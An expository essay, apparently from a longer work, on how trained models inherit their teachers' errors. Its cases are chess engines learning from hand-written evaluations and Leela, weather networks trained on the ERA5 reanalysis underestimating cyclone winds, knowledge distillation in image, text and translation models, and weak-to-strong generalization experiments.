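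Suppose White's bishop captures a pawn in the corner of the board, and Black shuts it in by advancing another pawn. A rule that only counts material puts White one pawn ahead. But within a few moves, Black's king captures the bishop, which is worth about three pawns. A search deep enough to reach that capture scores the original position at two pawns in Black's favour. A network trained on the original position with this score can learn that a bishop shut in the corner is nearly lost, even though the rule contains nothing about trapped bishops.

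During a game, the engine searches again and uses the network to score the positions where the search stops. If the labels came from searches 8 moves deep and the engine now looks 20 moves ahead, its scores carry some of the information that a 28-move search with the old hand-written evaluation would have found. *Chess AI* therefore calls the network a "search depth multiplier". Searching can correct errors in the hand-written evaluation because it applies the rules of chess exactly. The evaluation may misjudge a trapped bishop, but it can count the pieces correctly once the search reaches a position where the bishop is gone.

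In Stockfish's own tests, the network added 93 Elo points in 60,000 fast games and 89 in 40,000 slower games. On the Elo scale, the standard rating scale for chess, a 90-point lead means an expected score of about 63 percent. Stockfish 12, the first release to include the network, won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version, although its developers had also tuned the rest of the engine to suit the network.

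A much cruder teacher can produce a similar gain. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, built an engine for Chinese chess whose evaluation was a table giving each piece a value for each square. An engine using a network trained from this table beat the original by about 100 Elo. The original regularly fell for opening traps in which the opponent gives up four pawns for an attack, but they report that the new one did not. They had removed every training position in which a search changed the score by more than 0.7 pawns, because such positions disrupted training. The network must therefore have improved through many small adjustments or by relating pieces to one another, which a table of separate values can't do, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

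### Leela replaces the hand-written teacher

Stockfish soon changed its source of labels, and in June 2021 its developers adopted a network trained on data from Leela Chess Zero (Leela Chess Zero, *The importance of open data*, 2021). Leela is an open-source engine whose large network learns from games against itself, with no hand-written evaluation. Its training ultimately rests on the results of those games, which are ground truth, but only about play at Leela's own strength. The Stockfish developers reported an immediate gain of 3.6 Elo in fast games and 2.7 in slower ones, in a note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021).

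At first, then, replacing the teacher gained far less than replacing the rules with a network trained on their output had. Later networks used the new data more fully. Stockfish 14 used a larger network and combined billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports that Stockfish 15.1 needed to examine about 81,000 positions per move to play level with a fixed version of Leela when it used its network, and about 4.1 million when it used the hand-written evaluation. The paper also tested whether the engines gave equivalent positions, such as mirror images, the same score. On most of the tests, the hand-written version scored equivalent positions inconsistently less often than the network version when it examined 4.1 million positions, but it lost this advantage when limited to 81,000. Search evidently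 removes many of the errors in either evaluation.

The hand-written evaluation stayed in Stockfish for three years after the network arrived, and by the end it scored only positions in which one side was far ahead in material. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that deleting it lost about 2 Elo and removed a quarter of the code. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it, gained up to 27 Elo over its predecessor because of other changes. A second, smaller network took over the lopsided positions, but Stockfish 19 dropped it because it underperformed in some of them. A strong Leela network scored all the training positions for Stockfish 19, hundreds of billions of them, and the release gained up to 44 Elo over Stockfish 18.

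Deleting the rules from the engine could not remove anything the network had learned from them. Only training on the new labels could do that, and playing strength is a poor measure of whether it did, because an error that rarely decides a game hardly affects Elo.

### Fortresses, an error that search does not repair

In chess, a fortress is a position in which one side has much less material but the other side cannot break through. With correct play the game is a draw, yet an evaluation that counts material gives the stronger side a winning score. Searching deeper doesn't help, because the stronger side can shuffle its pieces for dozens of moves without losing anything. Every position at the end of the search therefore has the same material and the same wrong score.

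Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, measured how Rybka, then a leading rule-based engine, scored fortresses at different search depths. In one fortress, where a queen could make no progress against a bishop, Rybka's score stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 single moves. Scores from both Rybka and a second engine, Houdini, also levelled off in all 12 fortresses taken from an endgame manual. In winning positions, the score normally rises as the search goes deeper. A fortress score would change if the search reached the draw that follows 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, but that draw is usually too far ahead.

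Labels made by a hand-written evaluation and a moderate search would therefore have been wrong in the same direction for nearly every fortress. The 2020 network could easily have learned this systematic error.

Later versions of Stockfish certainly made such errors. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a computer tournament game in which Leela reached a fortress from a lost position. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and scored the position at +7 for itself. Its score stayed above +3, a winning probability of over 99 percent, for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. A network that Monroe and Chalmers trained on self-play games put the chance of a draw at 76 percent without any search. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports a similar game from April 2025, in which Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress that Stockfish scored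 as an almost certain loss for Leela.

These games don't prove that the hand-written rules still influence the network, because they took place after Stockfish had begun to learn from Leela. Some influence may have remained, since the training data for Stockfish 14 still included billions of positions that Stockfish had scored. But a small, fast network may also be unable to recognise a fortress however its training positions are labelled, or its training data may contain too few fortresses. Separating these causes would require a control model that had never learned from Stockfish's scores.

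The error also survives partly because of how Stockfish's developers select changes. A blog post, *generalisation isn't actually that important*, points out that every change must pass a long series of test games between versions of the engine. Fortresses are rare, so code that detects them has historically added too little strength to justify its complexity. Some fortresses cause Stockfish no trouble. Notes on a set of test positions in *Diversifying AI* (2023) suggest that it copes better when there are few lines to calculate than when it must recognise a pattern.

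Stockfish 18, released in 2026, scores fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions, according to its developers. They credit the search rather than the network's training labels, which were Leela's scores for over 100 billion positions. The search now adjusts the network's scores using patterns it finds as it runs.

Endgames with very few pieces offer a cleaner test, because computers have worked out the correct result of every such position. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) checked the engines' first-choice moves against these results. Without a real search, Stockfish 15.1 chose a move that gave up the win in 1.47 percent of won positions and the draw in 1.67 percent of drawn ones, compared with 1.32 and 1.07 percent for Leela. In the four types of endgame also tested with a search of 400 positions, both engines made far fewer errors. Stockfish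 ran at a setting that caps its strength, so its error rates may be overstated. Still, the gap between the engines was larger in drawn positions, which is consistent with the fortress games, where Stockfish also misjudged draws.

### What weather networks learn from a reanalysis

Weather-forecasting networks such as Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FourCastNet learn from data that come partly from a simulator and partly from measurements of the real atmosphere. The data set, ERA5, is a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A physics model computes how the atmosphere should develop, and the reconstruction repeatedly adjusts the result towards measurements from satellites, weather stations and other sources. ERA5 gives hourly values from 1940 onwards on a quarter-degree grid, a spacing of about 28 kilometres at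 the equator. The networks learn to predict the next ERA5 state from the current one, typically six hours ahead, and make longer forecasts by taking their own output as the next input.

The ERA5 reanalysis understates the winds of tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons), partly because each value in its grid stands for a whole cell, while the strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye. But Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025), in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*, cite earlier research showing that reanalyses understate these winds by more than the coarse grid can explain. Reanalyses are more accurate for the air pressure at a storm's centre.

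The networks also add their own error. Most are trained to minimize squared error, which makes the average of the possible outcomes the best single forecast. For example, a storm with 100-knot winds might be equally likely to pass over either of two towns, leaving the other with almost no wind. The forecast with the lowest expected error gives both towns about 50 knots, which matches neither possible outcome. This smoothing increases in longer forecasts because the storm's position is less certain.

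With invented figures for one storm, the shortfall in maximum wind might divide as follows:

| | Wind (knots) | Shortfall added |
|---|---|---|
| Observed maximum | 130 | |
| True winds averaged over grid cells | 100 | 30 (coarse grid) |
| ERA5 | 75 | 25 (bias of the reanalysis) |
| Network's forecast | 65 | 10 (smoothing by the network) |

Only the 25 knots in the third row are inherited error. A control model trained on perfect measurements averaged over the same grid would still fall short by 30 knots, and the forecast introduces the last 10. Scoring the forecast against ERA5, as developers often do, would reveal only those 10 knots.

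In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts from Artificial Intelligence*, DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024) scored four networks against observations of every northern-hemisphere cyclone from May to November 2023, following the US National Hurricane Center's procedure. The networks predicted the storms' paths about as well as the best operational models. But their forecasts of wind strength were worse than those of the simplest statistical method, which assumes that a storm will behave like past storms and continue its present trend. The networks nearly always predicted that the storm would weaken, especially in the first 24 hours.

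A storm's position is still fairly certain on the first day, so averaging over possible positions should weaken the forecast storm mostly later. The early drop looks more like the network reducing the storm to the strength that storms have in ERA5. But DeMaria's team started the forecasts from an American analysis instead of ERA5, and the change of input may have contributed. The evaluation measured the total bias without separating these causes.

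The first version of FourCastNet also produced an error unlike anything in ERA5. In three of more than 1,200 forecasts, it created winds of over 500 knots, several times stronger than in any real cyclone. The winds began as a tiny vortex beside the storm, or in one case over central China, and spread for thousands of kilometres. The error arose because the network was running on its own output, and its successor did not produce it.

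### Errors of the physics model that the networks avoid

Learning from a reanalysis also has an advantage, as the good forecasts of storm paths show. A physics model running five days ahead on its own accumulates errors, because each step starts from the slightly wrong result of the last. Networks trained on such forecasts would have learned these errors too. ERA5 does not accumulate errors in this way, because new measurements keep correcting it. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns how the atmosphere moved from one state to the next, at least where there were enough measurements to correct the simulator.

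This would explain why a student can beat a forecast from the same family of physics models that helped make its labels. DeMaria and colleagues cite tests by GraphCast's developers in which its median five-day error in predicting storm paths was about 10 percent lower than that of ECMWF's main forecast. In their own evaluation, adding the networks to the combination of models that the Hurricane Center relies on cut path errors by up to 11 percent at the longer ranges. The Center's five-day path forecasts have improved by about 2 percent a year since 2001, so an 11 percent cut equals more than five years of progress.

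Measurements correct a cyclone's path better than its peak winds because the path depends mainly on the large-scale flow around the storm, which a 28-kilometre grid represents well. The peak winds depend on processes near the centre that the grid cannot resolve. The teacher is therefore accurate about the path but biased about the peak winds, and the student inherits both the accuracy and the bias.

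### Correcting the winds with observed storms

The Hurricane Center already uses a simple correction for forecasts that arrive late. It takes the difference between the storm's current observed wind and the wind an earlier forecast predicted for that time, and adds it to the whole forecast. If the network predicted 60 knots for now and the observed wind is 100, every later value goes up by 40. For many physics models the Center lets this adjustment fade with time, but DeMaria's team kept it at full strength for the networks because their bias was so persistent. The method removes a constant shortfall but cannot detect whether a network has missed a coming change in the storm's strength.

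A more ambitious approach trains a second model to convert the coarse fields into observed winds. Earlier researchers trained such models on ERA5 itself, and these worked less well when given a network's forecasts. Gomez and colleagues explain that these models had learned to correct ERA5's bias but not the network's extra smoothing. They therefore trained theirs on forecasts from Pangu-Weather and the second version of FourCastNet, so that it could correct both errors at once.

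The correcting models took their targets from IBTrACS, an archive of observed cyclone positions and strengths worldwide, for 2013 to 2023. For each storm, the correcting model received the storm's initial strength and the network's forecast of wind, pressure and temperature within 30 degrees of its starting position. The corrected forecasts of maximum wind and central pressure were accurate and well calibrated up to five days ahead. Even a linear correction found useful information in the forecasts that was not in the starting conditions. The networks had therefore predicted much of what determines a storm's strength, although the strength they forecast was wrong.

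The IBTrACS observations record wind only in steps of 5 knots, and the older entries are less reliable, so Gomez and colleagues used only the most recent decade. The correction covers just two numbers per storm. The wind fields in the networks' forecasts remain as weak as before, so a flood or damage model that uses them as input still receives ERA5's bias.

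## Distillation from one neural network to another

When the teacher is a neural network, it can give the student a probability for every possible answer instead of a single label. These probabilities carry extra information, for example that a photographed truck looks a little like a bus and nothing like a tree. They also carry the teacher's mistakes and its confidence in each one.

### The distillation loss

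A classifying network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In distillation, both networks can first divide their scores by a number T, the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The student then minimises

loss = (1 − α) · H(y, p) + α · T² · KL(q_T, p_T)

- H(y, p) is the true-label term. The label y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, p is the student's probabilities, and H is the cross-entropy, which is small when the student gives the correct class a high probability.
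- KL(q_T, p_T) is the teacher term. It measures how far the student's probabilities at temperature T are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the teacher.
- T² makes up for the weaker pull that softened probabilities exert.

At a temperature of 1, each training step moves the student's score for a class in proportion to

pull = (1 − α)y + αq − p

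where q is the teacher's probability for that class. For a wrong class y is zero, so the student's score for it rises whenever αq is larger than p.

Suppose a teacher and a student network both classify objects ahead of a camera as trucks, overhead signs or shadows. Given an image of a truck, the student currently assigns the highest probability to "truck", but the teacher assigns 90 percent to "overhead sign".

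| | Truck (true) | Sign | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Student's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Pull from the label alone (α = 0) | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Pull at α = 0.1 | +0.305 | −0.21 | −0.095 |
| Pull at α = 0.5 | −0.075 | +0.15 | −0.075 |
| Pull at α = 0.9 | −0.455 | +0.51 | −0.055 |

At α = 0.5, the teacher already pulls the student away from the right answer, but only until the student's probabilities reach the mixed target of 0.525 for the truck and 0.45 for the sign. The student would still narrowly choose "truck", but above α = 0.54 it would choose "sign". In general, if a mistaken teacher gives probability a to the truth and b to its own answer, the teacher's answer wins when α exceeds 1/(1 + b − a), which is never below one half. When α is below one half, the label has the highest target probability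 on every training picture, but the student still learns that such trucks look much like signs, and this can lead it to choose the wrong answer on a new picture.

Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the teacher's probability for the sign from 0.90 to 0.68, and raising it to 4 lowers the probability to 0.51. The sign still has the highest probability at any temperature.

Compared with training on labels alone, adding a teacher shifts the student's training target by α(q − y), where q is the teacher's probability, y is the label and α is the weight given to the teacher. The shift is zero if the teacher reproduces the label exactly, so anything the student learns from the teacher comes from their differences. Some of these differences are improvements. If blurred shapes of a certain kind turn out to be trucks 70 percent of the time, a teacher that assigns a probability of 0.65 is closer to the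 truth than a label of 1 or 0. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) analyses the teacher's probabilities as noisy estimates of these true frequencies. Training on the estimates is steadier than training on labels until the noise passes a certain level, beyond which labels are better. Bayesian teachers, whose probabilities are usually better calibrated, raised their students' accuracy by up to 4.27 percent over students of ordinary teachers.

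### Agreement where the teacher is right and where it is wrong

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports the largest test of what this loss transfers from teacher to student, with 4,189 networks trained on seven data sets of images, sounds and text. In most of the experiments, the student had the same design and starting weights as its teacher, so it could in principle have become an exact copy.

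The researchers compared each distilled student with two kinds of control. One was a network with the teacher's design and starting weights, trained on the labels alone with the examples in a different order. The other was trained with the distillation loss, but with the teacher's probabilities replaced by equal probabilities for all classes. This kept the general benefit of softer targets and removed everything specific to the teacher. The researchers counted knowledge as transferred only if the student resembled its teacher significantly more than both controls did on most of their measures. They then measured agreement separately on test examples that the teacher got right and on those it got wrong. For the examples it got wrong, agreement meant giving the same wrong answer.

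The student often inherited little from the teacher. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the teacher fitted 99.98 percent of its training labels. A control disagreed with the teacher on 15.3 percent of test images, and a distilled student disagreed on 15.1 percent. The difference was small, as the formula predicts, because the outputs of such a teacher hardly differ from the labels. When the researchers trained the networks on randomly distorted photographs, the teacher fitted only 84 percent of the training labels but did better on the test. The control then disagreed with the teacher on 19.6 percent of test images, and the student on 13.6 percent. Agreement was about 12 percentage points higher for the student than for the control on images the teacher got wrong, a far larger increase than on those it got right.

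The imbalance was also large for Nano-GPT, a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Agreement with the teacher rose by up to 10 points on the characters the teacher got wrong and by just over 2 on those it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that agreement rose more on the teacher's errors in tests with speech, larger photographs, smaller students, and students that matched the teacher's internal activity instead of its output. They conclude that when distillation transfers anything substantial, it favours the teacher's errors.

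The control with equal probabilities was often the most accurate network. On the distorted photographs it reached 65.7 percent accuracy, against 64.4 percent for the best distilled student, so softer targets can account for much of the benefit that engineers attribute to the teacher. There were exceptions, such as a small student on ImageNet that reached 70.3 percent with a teacher and 68.4 percent with equal probabilities.

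### How much room agreement had to rise

Two competent networks already agree on most of the examples that either gets right, so agreement on right answers may have risen less simply because it started close to its maximum. This explanation depends on how often the control already agreed with the teacher, so Nano-GPT's accuracy of only 57 percent does not by itself rule it out.

Mason-Williams and colleagues' totals limit how often the control could have shared the teacher's errors. Out of 1,000 characters, the teacher got 573 right and 427 wrong, the control got 574 right, and the two agreed on 754. If both were right on B characters, they gave the same wrong answer on 754 − B, and only the control was right on 574 − B. The teacher was wrong on every character in these two groups, so together they total at most 427, and B must be at least 451. The control therefore agreed with at least 79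 percent of the teacher's right answers and at most 71 percent of its wrong ones.

The reported gains amount to about 12 more shared right answers and 43 more shared wrong ones. Whether that is a preference for errors depends on B:

| | B = 520 | B = 470 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers not yet shared | 53 | 103 |
| Share of these gained by distillation | 23% | 12% |
| Wrong answers not yet shared | 193 | 143 |
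| Share of these gained by distillation | 22% | 30% |

The totals are consistent with two explanations. The student may have moved equally far towards the teacher everywhere, in which case the imbalance is only a ceiling effect, or it may have copied errors more readily.

The extra agreement on errors also came with little loss of accuracy. The distilled student got about 581 characters right, 7 more than the control. Since it shared about 12 more right answers with the teacher, it can have lost only about 5 elsewhere. Most of the 43 new shared errors must therefore be characters that the control also got wrong, but with a different answer. These counts are approximate because the researchers measured gains against whichever control agreed with the teacher most. The student inherited roughly 5 errors per 1,000 characters if we count only characters it would otherwise have got right, or about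 43 if we count all the new cases where it gave the teacher's particular wrong answer. The second count matters more when several systems check one another, since comparing their answers won't reveal a mistake they share.

The temperature experiments are harder to explain by a ceiling. With a smaller student, Pico-GPT, the largest gains in agreement were as follows:

| Temperature | Where the teacher is right | Where the teacher is wrong | Student's best accuracy |
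|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 points | 6.32 points | 57.5% |
| 2 | 0.85 points | 3.80 points | 57.2% |
| 4 | 0.11 points | 2.20 points | 57.0% |

The ratio between the two gains grows from about 3 to 20. A pure ceiling effect would keep it roughly constant, because the room for improvement is nearly the same in each row. A higher temperature reduced the copying of errors, but it reduced the useful transfer faster. At a temperature of 4, the student did no better than a control without a teacher, which scored 57.1 percent.

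Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to the teacher's probabilities becoming nearly equal at very high temperatures. That explanation is incomplete if the loss includes the T² factor. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) shows that a very high temperature then makes the student match the teacher's raw scores, with every class weighted equally. A student of limited size therefore uses capacity on classes that hardly matter.

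### A planted error

A deliberate error avoids the question of ceilings, because the experimenter knows exactly what to look for. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a Nano-GPT teacher on a text in which "tha" replaced every "the". They then counted how the networks completed "th" on clean text:

| | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Control without the teacher | 106 | 665 |
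| Student, α = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student, α = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student, α = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

The control's 106 occurrences of "tha" probably come from words such as "that". The student inherited no measurable part of the teacher's excess of "tha" when the weight on the teacher, α, was 0.1, about a quarter at α = 0.5, and about 95 percent at α = 0.9. The loss always included the correct labels, which blocked this error when α was small. Many applications have no such labels, so α is effectively 1.

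### Students that exaggerate or depart from their teachers

Even at α = 1, a student rarely becomes a copy of its teacher. Stanton and colleagues distilled an image network into another of identical design, using photographs in 100 categories. As they added synthetic training images, the student agreed with its teacher more often but became less accurate, and it no longer outperformed the teacher. When the teacher was three networks combined, the student became slightly more accurate as agreement increased. Closer copying helps when the teacher is clearly better than the student would be if it trained alone. The main obstacle to copying was the training process, since students failed to match their teachers even on the training images.

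Later results conflict on how much a student benefits from agreeing with its teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that the gain from distillation rises strongly with agreement when the amount of training data varies. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between the two in language models, and on two sets of arithmetic problems, students that agreed more with their teachers did worse.

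In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared how confident student and teacher networks were in the teacher's chosen answer, example by example, in more than 20 settings. They found that students exaggerated the teacher's confidence levels. On image tasks, students were usually even less confident than the teacher where it was unsure. On most language tasks, they were even more confident where it was sure. The teacher's chosen answer may be wrong, so a student can become even more confident in an error the teacher was already confident about.

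They trace this to the tendency that Wu and colleagues also describe: training learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. In linear regression, a network trained for time t has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern of strength λ. The student learns a fraction of what the teacher learned, so the two fractions multiply. Take a strong pattern with λt = 3 and a weak one with λt = 0.3, and train both networks for the same time:

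| | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95% | 26% |
| Student | 90% | 7% |

The student keeps nearly all of each strong pattern and loses most of each weak one. If the weak patterns are mostly noise, the student outperforms its teacher. But if an error is part of a strong pattern, the student inherits nearly all of it.

### Memorisation and hallucination in translation

In machine translation, the student usually learns from the teacher's finished text without seeing the teacher's probabilities. The teacher translates every sentence in a training collection, and a smaller student learns from these translations instead of the original human ones. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) studied this method in five language directions, with 12 to 48 million sentence pairs each. As a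 control, they used a baseline network of the student's size trained on the original translations.

The students translated better than the baselines, but they also memorised more, reproducing the original translations word for word 3.4 percent more often. A stricter measure, extractive memorisation, counts the cases where a model produces the complete original translation after reading at most three quarters of the source. Students did this 57 percent more often than baselines, even though only 18.4 percent of the original translations appeared unchanged in the teachers' output. In one case, a model produced "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" from Polish words that mentioned only the team of Trinidad and Tobago, because the word for football had been cut off.

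Students also memorised things their teachers had not. When given only the beginning of a sentence, one student added the website name "AmarillasLatinas.net", which appeared in the full sentence, although its teacher translated the same beginning correctly. Of all the students' extractive memorisation, 59 percent was of teacher output.

Hallucinations, translations with little or no connection to the source, increased as well. Repetitive ones, in which the same pair of words recurs at least ten times, were 31 percent more common in students than in baselines. That average varied widely, and translation from Polish to English showed no increase. The figures for English to German show that two different things are happening:

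| | Teacher | Student | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractively memorised examples | 36,000 | 22,000 | 12,000 |
| Sentences given a stock translation that recurs at least five times | 0.70% | 0.65% | 0.56% |
| Repetitive hallucinations | 0.012% | 0.021% | 0.014% |

In the first two rows the student lies between its teacher and the baseline, as it should if it inherits the fault. In the third row the teacher has the lowest rate, so at least 9 of every 21 repetitions by the student must be new errors. Something in the teacher's text makes a small model more likely to fall into loops. One cause appears to be that the teachers chose the likeliest next word at each step. When they compared several candidate translations before choosing, the students' repetitions fell below the baseline's rate. (On-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own text, is another way to expose it to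 its own loops.)

The same students did better than their teachers on bad training data. Some source sentences are paired with the wrong translation, such as a French line about a cheese called Pikauba paired with German text about the world's most expensive cheese. On the lowest-quality pairs, the students' translations scored higher on an automatic quality estimate than those of the teachers or the baselines. The baselines also beat the teachers on these pairs, so part of the students' advantage arises because small networks cannot memorise odd pairs. The rest comes from the teachers, which had already replaced many of the bad translations with better ones.

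Students also barely copied the teacher's least confident outputs. When its confidence is low, the teacher probably translates similar sentences in different ways, so its errors average out.

Dankers and Raunak reduced the faults by briefly retraining the teacher before it produced the student's data. They trained it for 200 steps on 500,000 sentence pairs for which it was confident and its output was very close to the original translation. Its students then produced 59 percent fewer repetitive hallucinations and, on average, 24 percent less extractive memorisation, with almost no change in translation quality. Retraining on random pairs did not reduce the hallucinations. The reduction in memorisation is less certain, because it varied greatly between languages and did not occur in one of the five.

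### Noise that averages out and errors that do not

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, but engineers often record only one answer to train the student. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) shows that in linear regression, the student's expected squared error is the sum of the teacher's fixed error, a term proportional to the noise in the teacher's answers, and the noise in the true outcomes. Averaging k answers per question divides the term for noise in the teacher's answers by k but leaves the teacher's fixed error unchanged.

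They also distilled the language model GPT-2 into a smaller one on biomedical questions. Students that learned from single answers gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher, since each had seen only one of several possibilities. (In another of their experiments, the students' range was slightly wider than the teacher's.) Averaging five answers instead of using one raised the similarity between the students' answers and the correct ones from 0.319 to 0.365, on a scale where 1 is identical.

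Cui and Pei's other remedy combines the teacher's answer with the student's own, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the teacher's variance is four times the student's, the teacher's answer gets a weight of one fifth. This is a sensible way to handle noise, but it is dangerous when the teacher makes consistent errors, because a teacher that gives the same wrong answer every time has almost no variance and gets almost all the weight.

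The distillation loss does not reveal such an error either. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse a teacher that lacks one of the factors determining the true answer. They prove that the missing factor, however important, has no effect on the student's training or its final distance from the teacher, so the loss curve is the same for a sound teacher and a defective one. The missing factor increases only the student's distance from the truth.

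Where labels exist, engineers can correct the teacher's errors before the student learns from them. In *Can Students Beyond The Teacher?*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) take the teacher's probabilities for the true class and for the class it wrongly chose, and average each with the label's value for that class. They then rescale these two so that all the probabilities still sum to 1. In the truck example, this changes the teacher's 0.05 for "truck" to 0.51 and its 0.90 for "sign" to 0.44. Their students outperformed their teachers. They claim to be the first to achieve this, but Stanton and colleagues had already reported it.

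Newer methods adjust how heavily the student relies on the teacher for each example. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) argues that α should not be the same for all inputs, and *REDistill* (2026) uses a loss that gives unreliable teacher predictions less influence. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) trains the teacher to be less confident where it lacks knowledge. To handle a blind spot, any of these methods would need a sign of error other than the teacher's confidence.

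## Strong students trained by weaker teachers

In ordinary distillation, the teacher is usually at least as capable as the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied the reverse in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where a small language model labels the training data of a much larger one. The small model represents future human supervisors who have to train AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. If the large model learns to copy its teacher's answers, including the errors, its extra ability is wasted.

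### The share of the gap that a student recovers

The experiment needs three models for each task:

- The weak teacher is a small pretrained model that learns the task from ground truth and then labels new examples.
- The strong student is a larger pretrained model that learns only from those labels.
- The ceiling is the same large model trained on ground truth, so it serves as the control model.

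The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student no better than its teacher and 1 for a student that matches the ceiling model. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used the old model GPT-2 to teach a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to judge answers to science questions. The teacher was right on 64.7 percent of the test, the student on 77.9 percent and the ceiling model on 93.4 percent. The student therefore recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling model, a PGR of 0.46. It makes 155 more errors per 1,000 answers than the ceiling model, but the PGR doesn't show how many of these it copied from the teacher and how many are new.

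The PGR also counts what the student could do before the teacher labelled anything. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a case in which the teacher scored 43.1 percent on general-knowledge questions, the trained student 74.7 percent and the ceiling 81.2 percent, giving a PGR of 0.83. But the student scored 73.8 percent before any training, which is already a PGR of 0.81. The paper therefore measures recovery from the untrained student's score, and by that measure the teacher's labels produced only 12 percent of the gain that true labels did.

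### Results by task in 2023

Burns's team used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging answers to questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A "confidence loss", described below |
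| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to 0.4 or more when the models were close in size | Passing the task up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the ratings |

A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, and developers use it to train the chatbot. The poor result on this task was the most worrying, because this is where human judgement most directly shapes a model's behaviour. In chess, some large students with very weak teachers did worse than the same models without extra training, so their teachers' labels made them worse even where they still beat those teachers.

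The language tasks may have been too easy a test, since the large models had probably seen similar questions and answers during pretraining. Burns and colleagues checked this with photographs. They used AlexNet, an old image network, to train a classifier built on a newer network that had learned from unlabeled pictures. The teacher's accuracy was 56.6 percent, the student's was 64.2 percent and the ceiling was 74.9 percent, which gives a PGR of 0.42.

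The improvement still seems to depend on pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of snapshots of language models taken during pretraining and found that the ability to surpass a weak teacher appeared abruptly once pretraining had gone far enough. In the paper's theory, the student improves before stalling at a level set by the teacher's bias.

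### How students come to copy the teacher's errors

With unlimited labels and plain training, a large enough student should copy its teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw students with limited data move in that direction. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, accuracy on the true answers often rose early in training and then fell, even before the student had seen every example once. The student can't have been memorising examples by repetition, so it must have been learning the pattern of the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires ground truth.

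Agreement between student and teacher is another sign of copying. Imagine a teacher that is right on 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and two students that learn from it in different ways:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated errors | 180 | 90 |
| Corrected errors | 120 | 210 |
| New errors | 60 | 50 |
| Agreement with the teacher | 82% | 74% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 86% |

The student's agreement with the teacher is higher than the teacher's accuracy, here 70 percent, whenever the student repeats more of the teacher's errors than it adds new ones. Agreement is lower than the student's own accuracy when the student corrects more of the teacher's errors than it repeats, as student B does. With plain training, Burns's students resembled student A on every kind of task, and their agreement was often well above the teacher's accuracy.

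The confidence loss pushes a student towards the behaviour of student B by letting it overrule the teacher. The student trains towards a mixed target:

target = (1 − α) · teacher's probability + α · student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student predicts "yes". At α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training strengthens the student's prediction instead of reversing it. This is the distillation loss with the student's own prediction in place of the true label.

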